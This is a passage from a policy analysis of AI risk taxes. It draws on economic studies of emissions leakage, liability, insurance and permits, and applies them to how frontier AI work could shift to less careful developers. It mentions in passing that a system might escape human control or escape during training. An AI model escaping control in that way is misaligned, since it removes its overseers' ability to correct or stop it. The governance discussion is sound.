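Electricity can cross a state line almost instantly if the power plants and transmission lines already exist. Fowlie (2009), in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, simulated a carbon market for California's electricity that exempted plants in other states. In the simulation, the partial market achieved about a third of the emissions cuts of a market that included every plant, at more than twice the cost per ton.

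Part of the two-thirds shortfall arises because the exempt plants make no cuts of their own, even if they sell no more electricity to California than before, so less than two thirds of the cuts leaked away. In the break-even calculation, an exemption can both raise d, the share of abandoned work that others take up, and remove Y, the work that the less careful producers would have given up themselves. The result comes from a simulation, so it depends on Fowlie's assumptions about how power companies compete.

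The direction of the effect depends on which producers are cleaner. Fowlie found that if the regulated producers pollute less than the exempt ones, emissions are higher than they would be if the rule covered everyone. This matches the displacement claim, in which the taxed AI developers are more cautious than the untaxed ones.

A partial rule can sometimes be better for society than a complete one. Fowlie derives this result for an industry with a few unequal firms. Such firms already produce less than they would under full competition, which keeps prices high. A carbon price on all of them can reduce output further, and exempting some firms limits that reduction. Frontier AI also has only a few unequal firms, but Fowlie's result is a poor argument for exemptions from an AI risk tax, because the tax is meant to reduce frontier work.

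### Staying small and splitting up

Firms can also avoid a rule by staying below its threshold. In France, many labor laws start to apply when a company has 50 employees, and some companies stay just below that number. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses the size distribution of French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what the laws cost. It finds a cost equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor, or about 23 extra salaries for a company with 1,000 employees.

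An earlier version of the study found that workers lost most from the laws, large firms lost somewhat less, and small firms gained. Small firms can gain because larger ones hire fewer people, which pushes down wages. Untaxed AI developers would benefit in the same way if a tax on their rivals made chips cheaper to rent.

The 2.3% figure comes from fitting an economic model to the sizes of firms, not from watching firms respond to a new law. It also doesn't show whether firms with 49 employees are more dangerous to their workers than firms with 50. So the French case is evidence that thresholds hold some firms back and help others, but not that they increase harm.

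Companies may also split up to avoid a rule. In the 1970s, American authorities began to enforce liability more aggressively for workplace hazards such as cancer-causing chemicals. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argued in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* that companies responded by handing their most dangerous tasks to separate firms. Because of the long delay between exposure and disease, a small firm could do the work for ten years, pay out its profits and close before its former workers became ill. The number of small firms in hazardous industries grew during this period.

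Boomhower criticizes this kind of evidence because it compares industries that may differ in other ways. Small firms might have multiplied in a hazardous industry because its technology changed or because large companies contracted out more work of every kind. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* studied a related question by comparing pollution laws across American states and over time. Strict liability, which makes polluters pay even if they weren't negligent, reduced the number and severity of toxic releases. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but their number didn't necessarily grow. Liability therefore seems more likely to have moved some dangerous work to small firms than to have created many new ones.

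### Why the results differ

| Case | When firms had to pay | Which firms could avoid paying | How easily the work could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas oil and gas | Every year, before any damage | Almost none that stayed in business | Wells could change owners but not leave the state |
| American workplace hazards | After the harm, often decades later | Small firms that closed or went bankrupt | Companies could hand tasks to other firms |
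| British bank lending | Before any losses, by raising more capital or lending less | Foreign branches | Borrowers could switch to a branch in the same country |
| California electricity (simulated) | As they produced emissions | Plants in other states | Power could arrive over existing lines |
| French labor laws | Once they had 50 employees | Firms with fewer than 50 employees | Smaller firms could do more of the work |

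The timing of the charge probably explains much of the contrast between Texas oil and workplace hazards. In both cases, some firms were small and too poor to pay the damages they might owe, so liability gave them an advantage over richer rivals. The Texas bonds removed much of that advantage by making these firms pay a premium up front.

A charge that applies before any harm occurs can still shift business to firms that are exempt. British banks had to meet their capital requirements before any loan went bad, but a third of the lending they gave up went to UK branches of foreign banks, which those requirements didn't cover. In Texas, the buyer of a well needed a bond just as the seller did, so careless producers couldn't pass their wells to an exempt rival.

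Texas also had the advantage that nobody can move an oil well. A producer that didn't want to buy a bond could only sell, shut down or pay a steep temporary fee. If producers could have pumped the same oil from a state without the rule, many small ones might have moved instead of quitting.

These explanations are partly guesswork, because the five cases also differ in product, decade and kind of harm. No study changed only one of the three conditions.

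### How far the results apply to AI

Of the five cases, Texas comes closest to the screening claim, but its danger was distributed differently from that of frontier AI. The small companies that produced a fifth of the state's oil and gas committed about 95% of the rule violations and left nearly all of the abandoned wells. An old well that produces a barrel a day can pollute as much groundwater as a far more profitable one. In frontier AI, much of the danger comes from the largest training runs, so a tax could make dozens of small developers quit and remove very little of the risk.

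The producers that took over in Texas were both larger and more careful. Among AI developers, careful companies such as Anthropic are well funded, but so are xAI and Meta, whose safety ratings are much lower. If a startup quit, its chips and staff could go to any of these companies.

Frontier AI also has far fewer companies than the Texas oil industry. Texas had about 5,300 producers in 2001, so Boomhower could estimate an average effect that didn't depend on any one company. With around ten leading AI developers, the result of a tax could depend on whether one particular company quit, moved abroad or persuaded its investors to pay, which the Texas average can't predict. A small oil producer also has almost no effect on the world price of oil, so its competitors have little reason to react when it leaves, but AI developers watch one another closely and may change their plans if one leaves.

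The British banks are a better guide to cases where exempt rivals already operate in the same market, and they show that displacement can fall well short of 100% even then. But the 33% figure depends on how much the branches could lend and how willing borrowers were to switch, so it isn't an estimate for AI, where the rate would depend largely on the supply of chips.

Companies can move AI training more easily than an oil well but less easily than electricity. Training abroad requires a large data center with enough free chips, and building one takes years. Once such data centers exist, an exemption for foreign training would work more like the one in Fowlie's simulation.

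The workplace cases are most relevant to liability for AI disasters. A large developer could pay a small contractor to run its riskiest experiments, and the contractor could go bankrupt if something went wrong. A compute tax that a cloud company collected in advance would be harder to avoid this way, if the contractor's training run was above the threshold. Aging oil wells suggest a related risk. A developer that no longer wanted to be responsible for a powerful model could sell it to a company with less money and weaker security.

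The French case probably understates the problem with AI thresholds. A company that stops hiring at 49 employees usually does less work than it otherwise would, but a developer that stays under a compute threshold by training more efficiently may still build the same dangerous model.

None of these industries offers a prize that could go to a single winner. A foreign branch that made an extra loan earned some interest, and its competitors could still make loans the next day. A less careful AI developer that took up a third of the abandoned work might reach a dangerous capability first, and the harm would then be much greater than we would expect from the displacement rate. Texas producers left when a bond cost more than their wells were worth to them, but a tax is much less likely to exceed the value of the prize that an AI developer hopes to win.

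Texas could also plug wells after producers abandoned them, at public expense, although sometimes too late to protect the groundwater. Nobody can shut down an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, or a system that has escaped human control.

Frequent accidents also made the Texas rule easier to judge, because Boomhower could count violations, blowouts and abandoned wells over about ten years. A government with an AI risk tax would have no such record of catastrophes, and it couldn't wait for a catastrophe if even one could be irreversible. It would have to rely on near misses, security breaches and data on who was training large models and where.

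## Tax designs meant to stop the shift

A flat compute tax charges careful and careless developers the same rate and misses anyone outside the government's reach. Some alternatives change what careful developers pay relative to careless ones. Others are meant to cover developers that a domestic tax would miss.

| Design | Shift it limits | Shift it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tax rate after a safety audit | From careful to careless developers that both owe the tax | To developers that don't owe it |
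| Credit for safety spending | From safety work to capability work | To developers that ignore the credit, or relabel ordinary work as safety |
| Levy on chips or cloud compute | To startups and to open-weight developers without sales | To chips already sold or made elsewhere |
| Charge on foreign models at the point of sale | To foreign companies selling in the taxing country | To free downloads and sales elsewhere |
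| Required insurance or bonds | To small developers that couldn't pay for a disaster | To rich but careless developers |
| Shared liability | To careless members of the group | To developers outside the group |
| Tradable permits under a cap | To any developer that needs a permit, if careless ones need more permits | To hidden projects |

### A lower rate after a safety audit

Suppose two developers each spend $100 million on compute. The tax on that spending is 20%, but it falls to 5% for a developer that passes a safety audit. The careful developer passes and owes $5 million, while the careless one owes $20 million.

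The discount can keep a careful developer in business. Among the four hypothetical developers with $150 million computing bills, the careful one with ordinary prospects could afford a tax of only $10 million, so it quit under a flat 10% tax, which came to $15 million. At the audited rate it would owe $7.5 million and stay. Its careless counterpart could afford $45 million, so it would pay the full $30 million and stay. The top rate would have to exceed 30% to make it quit.

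The discount also shifts chips toward careful developers. In the earlier example with a fixed supply of 100 units, careful developers rented 60 units and careless ones 40, at $100 each. A tax of $5 a unit on careful developers and $20 on careless ones lowers the rent to $89. Careful developers then pay $94 including the tax and rent 63.6 units, while careless ones pay $109 and rent 36.4. If each unit rented by a careless developer carries three times the risk of one rented by a careful developer, total risk falls from 180 points to 172.8. The $10 tax on careful developers alone raised it to 184.8.

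The discount works even if many careless developers escape the tax. Careful developers gain chips as long as they pay less than the average careless developer, counting those that pay nothing. In the example, the tax must cover more than a quarter of careless developers' compute for this to happen. If it covers none, risk rises to 182.4, which is still less than it would be without the discount.

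In the race model by Jensen and colleagues, however, taxing the careless developer more makes it cut safety in some cases. The table applies the two tax rates to the same two developers as before, one of which has more to lose from a disaster.

| Tax on compute | Chance of disaster if the safety–performance trade-off is weak (θ = 0.5) | Chance of disaster if it is strong (θ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
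| None | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| 20% for both | 16.5% | 14.7% |
| 5% for the careful developer, 20% for the careless one | 16.4% | 14.9% |

With the weak trade-off, the careless developer buys about a sixth less safety compute under the discounted tax, and its chance of causing a disaster rises from 9.8% to 10.2%. With the strong trade-off, the tax reduces risk, but the discount removes most of that benefit, because much of it came from taxing the careful developer.

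However, these figures assume that the careless developer can't earn the lower rate, which would save it $15 million. If the safety work needed to pass the audit costs $10 million, the developer comes out $5 million ahead by doing it. If the work costs $25 million, the developer pays the higher rate instead and may cut safety as the model predicts. The discount therefore has to be large compared with the cost of passing. Lowering the rate in several steps would help, because a developer that can't afford to pass the whole audit would still have a reason to do part of the work.

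A percentage discount is also worth more to large developers. A developer with $20 million of compute saves only $3 million by passing the audit, which may not cover the cost of preparing for it. A careful startup could then pay the rate meant for careless developers unless the government helped pay for its audit.

### Who has to pass the audit

Often one company trains a general model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as summarizing medical notes. A government might audit only the second company, since its product is what reaches the public. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) shows how this can make the product less safe.

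In the model, the base developer invests in safety and performance first. The specialist then adds to both, and the two companies share the revenue. Suppose they share it equally, each point of safety or performance earns 1 unit of revenue, and adding x points costs a company x². Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 points of safety, for a total of 0.5.

Now the government requires the finished product to have at least 0.4 points of safety. The base developer stops investing in safety because it knows the specialist must reach 0.4 anyway. It loses 0.05 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs. The specialist does the minimum, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

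This happens only when the required level is no higher than the companies would have reached anyway. In the example, a requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this general form, at least one weak requirement on the specialist backfires whenever both companies would otherwise invest in both safety and performance.

Well-chosen safety requirements for both companies avoid the problem. If the base developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each company had held back because it couldn't trust the other to contribute, and the requirements remove that worry.

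The model doesn't include taxes, and Laufer and colleagues warn against using it to choose between taxes and other policies. Competition between base developers could also weaken the effect, because specialists could buy from a safer supplier. But a tax discount for safe products would create a similar temptation if only the company selling the product had to pass the audit. For frontier AI, that company also acts too late to prevent some of the danger, such as someone stealing the base model or the model escaping during training.

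### Credits for safety spending

A government could instead pay developers to do safety work. Arbel proposes a tax credit for safety research and rules that let companies deduct the cost of testing and alignment work faster than the cost of making models more capable. Customers would get a credit for buying AI products certified as reliable, like the tax breaks for energy-efficient appliances. Developers that endangered the public would pay tax surcharges and repay earlier tax benefits.

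Which companies benefit from a tax incentive depends on its form. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a short online post, gives the example of letting a company deduct an extra 50% of a safety researcher's salary. On a $1 million salary, the extra deduction saves a profitable American company $105,000 at the 21% corporate tax rate. A loss-making company saves nothing that year, so the deduction would help Google and Meta before it helped OpenAI or Anthropic. A credit that the government pays out in cash, even to companies that owe no tax, would avoid this delay.

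Relabeling is harder to prevent. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on safety and $900 million on capability research, and the government gives a 20% credit for safety spending, worth $20 million. If the developer reclassifies as safety $100 million of work on making its model follow instructions, the credit doubles to $40 million without any new safety work. The new label might be honest, since a model that follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell. The developer could then spend the extra $20 million on chips.

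Arbel calls this kind of relabeling "safety-washing" and suggests that the tax authority require detailed records and use industry benchmarks to check claims. The Internal Revenue Service already judges what counts as research for existing tax credits. Telling safety research from capability research would be harder, because the same experiment can serve both purposes. A narrower credit, for outside testing or protecting model weights, would be easier to check but would leave out much of the research on controlling advanced systems.

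The government also has to decide whether a tax credit should cover all safety spending or only increases. Covering all of it pays careful developers for work they would have done anyway. Covering only increases costs less, but it gives a careless developer that raises its safety budget from $10 million to $30 million as much as a careful one that goes from $200 million to $220 million.

A tax credit doesn't affect a careless developer that doesn't claim it. It may keep careful developers from cutting safety or falling behind, but it doesn't slow frontier work and could speed it up.

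### Penalties and rewards

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) compares penalties for unsafe development with rewards for safe development. In its model, developers race in pairs for a large prize. Unsafe developers move faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their own gains. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

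If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, developers choose safety without outside pressure when the chance of disaster is above 78%. Below 33%, developers as a group do better by taking the risk. Between these limits, they would all do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway. When unsafe development is s times as fast, the upper limit is 1 − 1/(3s) and the lower limit is 1 − 1/s.

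Safe developers can respond by slowing an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. They can also speed up another safe developer by sharing knowledge or staff, for example. Either action slows the developer that takes it. The table shows how high the chance of disaster must be before developers using each incentive do better than unsafe ones. Speeds are multiples of a safe developer's normal speed.

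| Incentive | Chance of disaster needed |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Penalty that slows both developers by 0.75 | 67% |
| Penalty that slows both developers by 1.5 | 33% |
| Reward that adds 0.75 and costs 0.75 | 78% |
| Reward that adds 3 and costs 1.5 | 44% |

A penalty can work even if it hurts the developer imposing it as much as its target. A reward helps only if it speeds up the recipient more than it slows the developer giving it. But when the chance of disaster is below 33%, a penalty that hurts its target a lot and the developer imposing it only a little suppresses fast development that would have benefited the group, while rewards don't. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when the danger is clearly high.

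The result gives only limited support for rewarding AI developers instead of taxing them. A disaster in the model harms only the developer that took the risk. If it also killed bystanders, much of the fast development that the model counts as useful would be harmful, and penalties would be justified at a lower chance of disaster. The model also counts faster safe development as a benefit, while an AI risk tax is meant to slow frontier work. Developers in the model penalize each other, and doing so slows their own work. A state tax wouldn't slow the careful developer in this way, so it could be more effective, but it could also suppress more useful work if the danger turned out to be low.

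In a later review, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Han (2022) reports that penalizing unsafe behavior only when there is a voluntary safety commitment reduces that behavior without suppressing useful work. A careless developer could refuse to make such a commitment, so a government could offer the 5% tax rate to developers that do, and charge the full rate plus a penalty to any that break it.

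### Required insurance and bonds

*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that insurance can lead small firms to take the right amount of care even when they could escape fines through bankruptcy. As with the Texas oil bonds, firms pay before any accident, and careful firms can pay less.

Underground fuel tanks at American gas stations provide good evidence that pricing by risk matters. Old steel tanks rust and leak gasoline into groundwater. In the late 1980s, federal rules began requiring tank owners to show that they could pay for a cleanup, through either private insurance or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds, which typically charged about $100 a year per tank, regardless of its age or condition.

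Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Insurers charged far more for dangerous tanks. In 1997, one insurer charged $825 a year for a new three-tank fiberglass system and $3,800 for one with bare steel tanks from 1975. Another refused to insure the old system.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) found in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* that, after the change, the share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to the neighboring states. The drop amounts to more than 3,000 avoided leaks over eight years and around $400 million saved in cleanup costs. Owners had a reason to close or replace old tanks before they leaked. A double-walled tank cost about $3,000 more than a basic one but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value.

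The comparison is convincing because owners had to be covered in all three states, and nearly all of them used the cheap state fund where there was one. The result therefore doesn't just reflect careful owners choosing private insurance. The main difference was whether the price depended on risk, which is also the difference between a flat compute tax and one with an audited discount.

But the study provides little evidence about displacement. A gas station can't move to another state, and any nearby rival had to buy insurance too. Insurers also had many accidents to learn from. In 2010, the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that American fuel tanks had about 6,300 new leaks a year. Insurers have no such record of AI catastrophes to use in setting premiums. If they can't tell careful developers from careless ones, they may charge everyone a similar rate, and compulsory insurance would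 then work like a flat tax that is hardest on small firms.

A rule aimed at small developers would also miss rich, careless ones. The fuel-tank rules let large oil companies insure themselves if they passed strict financial tests, and a similar exemption for AI would probably apply to Meta and xAI's owner, SpaceX. The fuel-tank rules required cover of only $1 million per leak, whereas an AI disaster could cost more than any insurer could pay. A small developer would be no more able than before to pay for harm beyond its policy's limit.

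### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one frontier company causes a disaster it can't pay for, the others should cover the rest. If the damage is $100 billion and the company responsible can pay $10 billion, a rival with a one-third share of the remaining $90 billion would owe $30 billion.

The threat of that bill gives careful companies a strong reason to watch careless ones. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and to give away tools that make models safer, since a rival's safer model would reduce their own exposure. They might also insure one another through a joint fund that charged safer members less, as many large American law firms do. Some of this cooperation might need an antitrust exemption.

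A company might take more risks if it expected others to pay for the harm it caused. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make the others pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. But bankruptcy could itself shift work elsewhere, because the failed company's staff and assets might go to a less scrupulous or foreign rival. Friedman therefore considers exceptions that would keep some companies in business, such as making the responsible company repay the others over time.

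Each company's share is supposed to reflect its riskiness, but the factors Friedman suggests, including compute, parameter count and AI revenue, mostly measure size. A careful company with a large model could owe more than a careless one with a smaller model, and an open-weight developer without sales would have no AI revenue to count. The formula would have to include audit results to favor careful companies.

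A foreign developer outside the scheme would owe nothing, which would give it a cost advantage over every member. Even the whole industry might not be able to pay for the worst disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Members also have nothing to fear unless courts would hold the responsible company liable.

### Charging chips or cloud compute

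Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design the best AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. A levy collected at the factory would apply to chips bought by startups, open-weight developers and foreign buyers, so developers would gain much less by moving work from one group to another. But the United States couldn't collect it from SMIC, the Chinese chip maker, without China's cooperation. Chips already in use would also go untaxed unless governments charged for using them.

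A levy on all developers might not slow frontier work at first. If every developer in the fixed-supply example owes $10 a unit, the rent falls from $100 to $90. Each still pays $100 a unit in total, so none changes how much they train. Work doesn't shift between developers, but risk doesn't fall either. The levy would reduce frontier work only later, as lower rents led companies to build fewer data centers.

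A government that wanted faster results could have cloud companies collect the tax at rates based on safety audits. Customers with a safety certificate would pay 5%, and all others, including foreign developers that refused an audit, would pay 20%. Developers that own their chips would need to pay the same rates directly.

Developers might also turn to consumer hardware, such as the graphics cards in gaming computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* discusses the danger that one buyer could gather consumer hardware equal to 5% to 10% of the 2026 stock without anyone noticing. If production seemed likely to double, the AI Futures Project's plan would require permits for these chips, or a redesign that prevents AI training on them.

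### Charging foreign models when they are sold

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, favor taxing tokens at the point of sale, because the tax then applies wherever the model runs. They aim to protect tax revenue and living standards, but an AI risk tax could use the same method. For example, the government could charge a foreign seller 5% of its sales if its model had passed an audit and 20% if it had not.

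The charge would stop a careless foreign company from undercutting careful domestic ones in the taxing country. But like other sales taxes, it would miss free downloads and do little to slow the company's training. If a tenth of the company's revenue came from that country, a 20% charge would cost it at most 2% of its total revenue. The company could pay that, or leave the market and keep training.

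### Permits under a cap

A government could cap the amount of frontier work by issuing tradable permits and letting the market set their price, instead of fixing the price with a tax and letting developers decide how much work to do. Permits would limit even developers who expect such a large prize that no realistic tax would deter them, because they couldn't buy more permits than the government issued.

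An ordinary cap on compute doesn't stop work from shifting to less careful developers. For example, if careful developers create one point of risk per permit and careless ones create three, selling nine permits from the first group to the second raises risk by 18 points without changing total compute. To address this, Christoph (2026) proposes risk-weighted permits in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. A regulator would cap the compute used in high-stakes training runs, and developers that did badly in independent evaluations would need more permits for the same amount of compute.

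Suppose a unit of work adds three points of risk when a careless developer does it and one point when a careful developer does, and each point requires one permit. If careful developers give up nine units, careless ones can use those nine permits for only three more units, and total risk doesn't change. When permit requirements match the true risks, the government is capping total risk, so trading can't raise it. If careless developers needed only 1.5 permits per unit, they could do six more units, and total risk would rise by nine points.

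Christoph acknowledges that developers might split training runs to stay below the threshold, and that regulators could issue too many permits, as they did in the early years of the EU's carbon market. *AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes a market with different aims: to reward efficient computing, save energy and make AI research affordable for academics and smaller companies. If it succeeded, it could bring more developers close to the frontier, which may be the opposite of what a risk tax is meant to do.

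A national cap would still not cover foreign developers. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, addresses this with an agreement between the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the two countries would control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centers that both could inspect. They would also let compute production grow at most fourfold a year and use tradable permits.

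That would close most of the routes to other developers, but it requires more cooperation than either country has shown. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, also doubts that an American president could impose such a plan. Private companies own the laboratories and data centers, Congress controls the money, courts protect property rights, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

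### Work that goes out of sight

Critics argue that permits would drive dangerous work into secret laboratories. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. It thinks a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan doesn't delay advanced AI indefinitely.

More efficient training could make those hidden chips more useful. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months in past years. If that continued for four years, the compute needed would fall 64-fold, and chips equal to 1.5% of today's stock could do nearly as much as the whole stock can now. But efficiency would probably improve more slowly under a cap, and a secret project might not learn about every improvement.

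Risk-weighted permits give the least careful developers the most reason to train in secret. A developer facing expensive permits can also train less, so it hides only if hiding costs less than the permits. Suppose a secret project adds $50 million in costs and has a 50% chance of discovery, with a $200 million fine. Hiding then costs $150 million on average. A careful developer whose permits cost $100 million stays visible, but a careless one that needs three times as many permits would pay $300 million, so it hides.

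The fine would have to exceed $500 million to deter the careless developer. A small company might not have that much, so the government would also need penalties that don't depend on the company's wealth, such as seizing its chips or prosecuting its managers.
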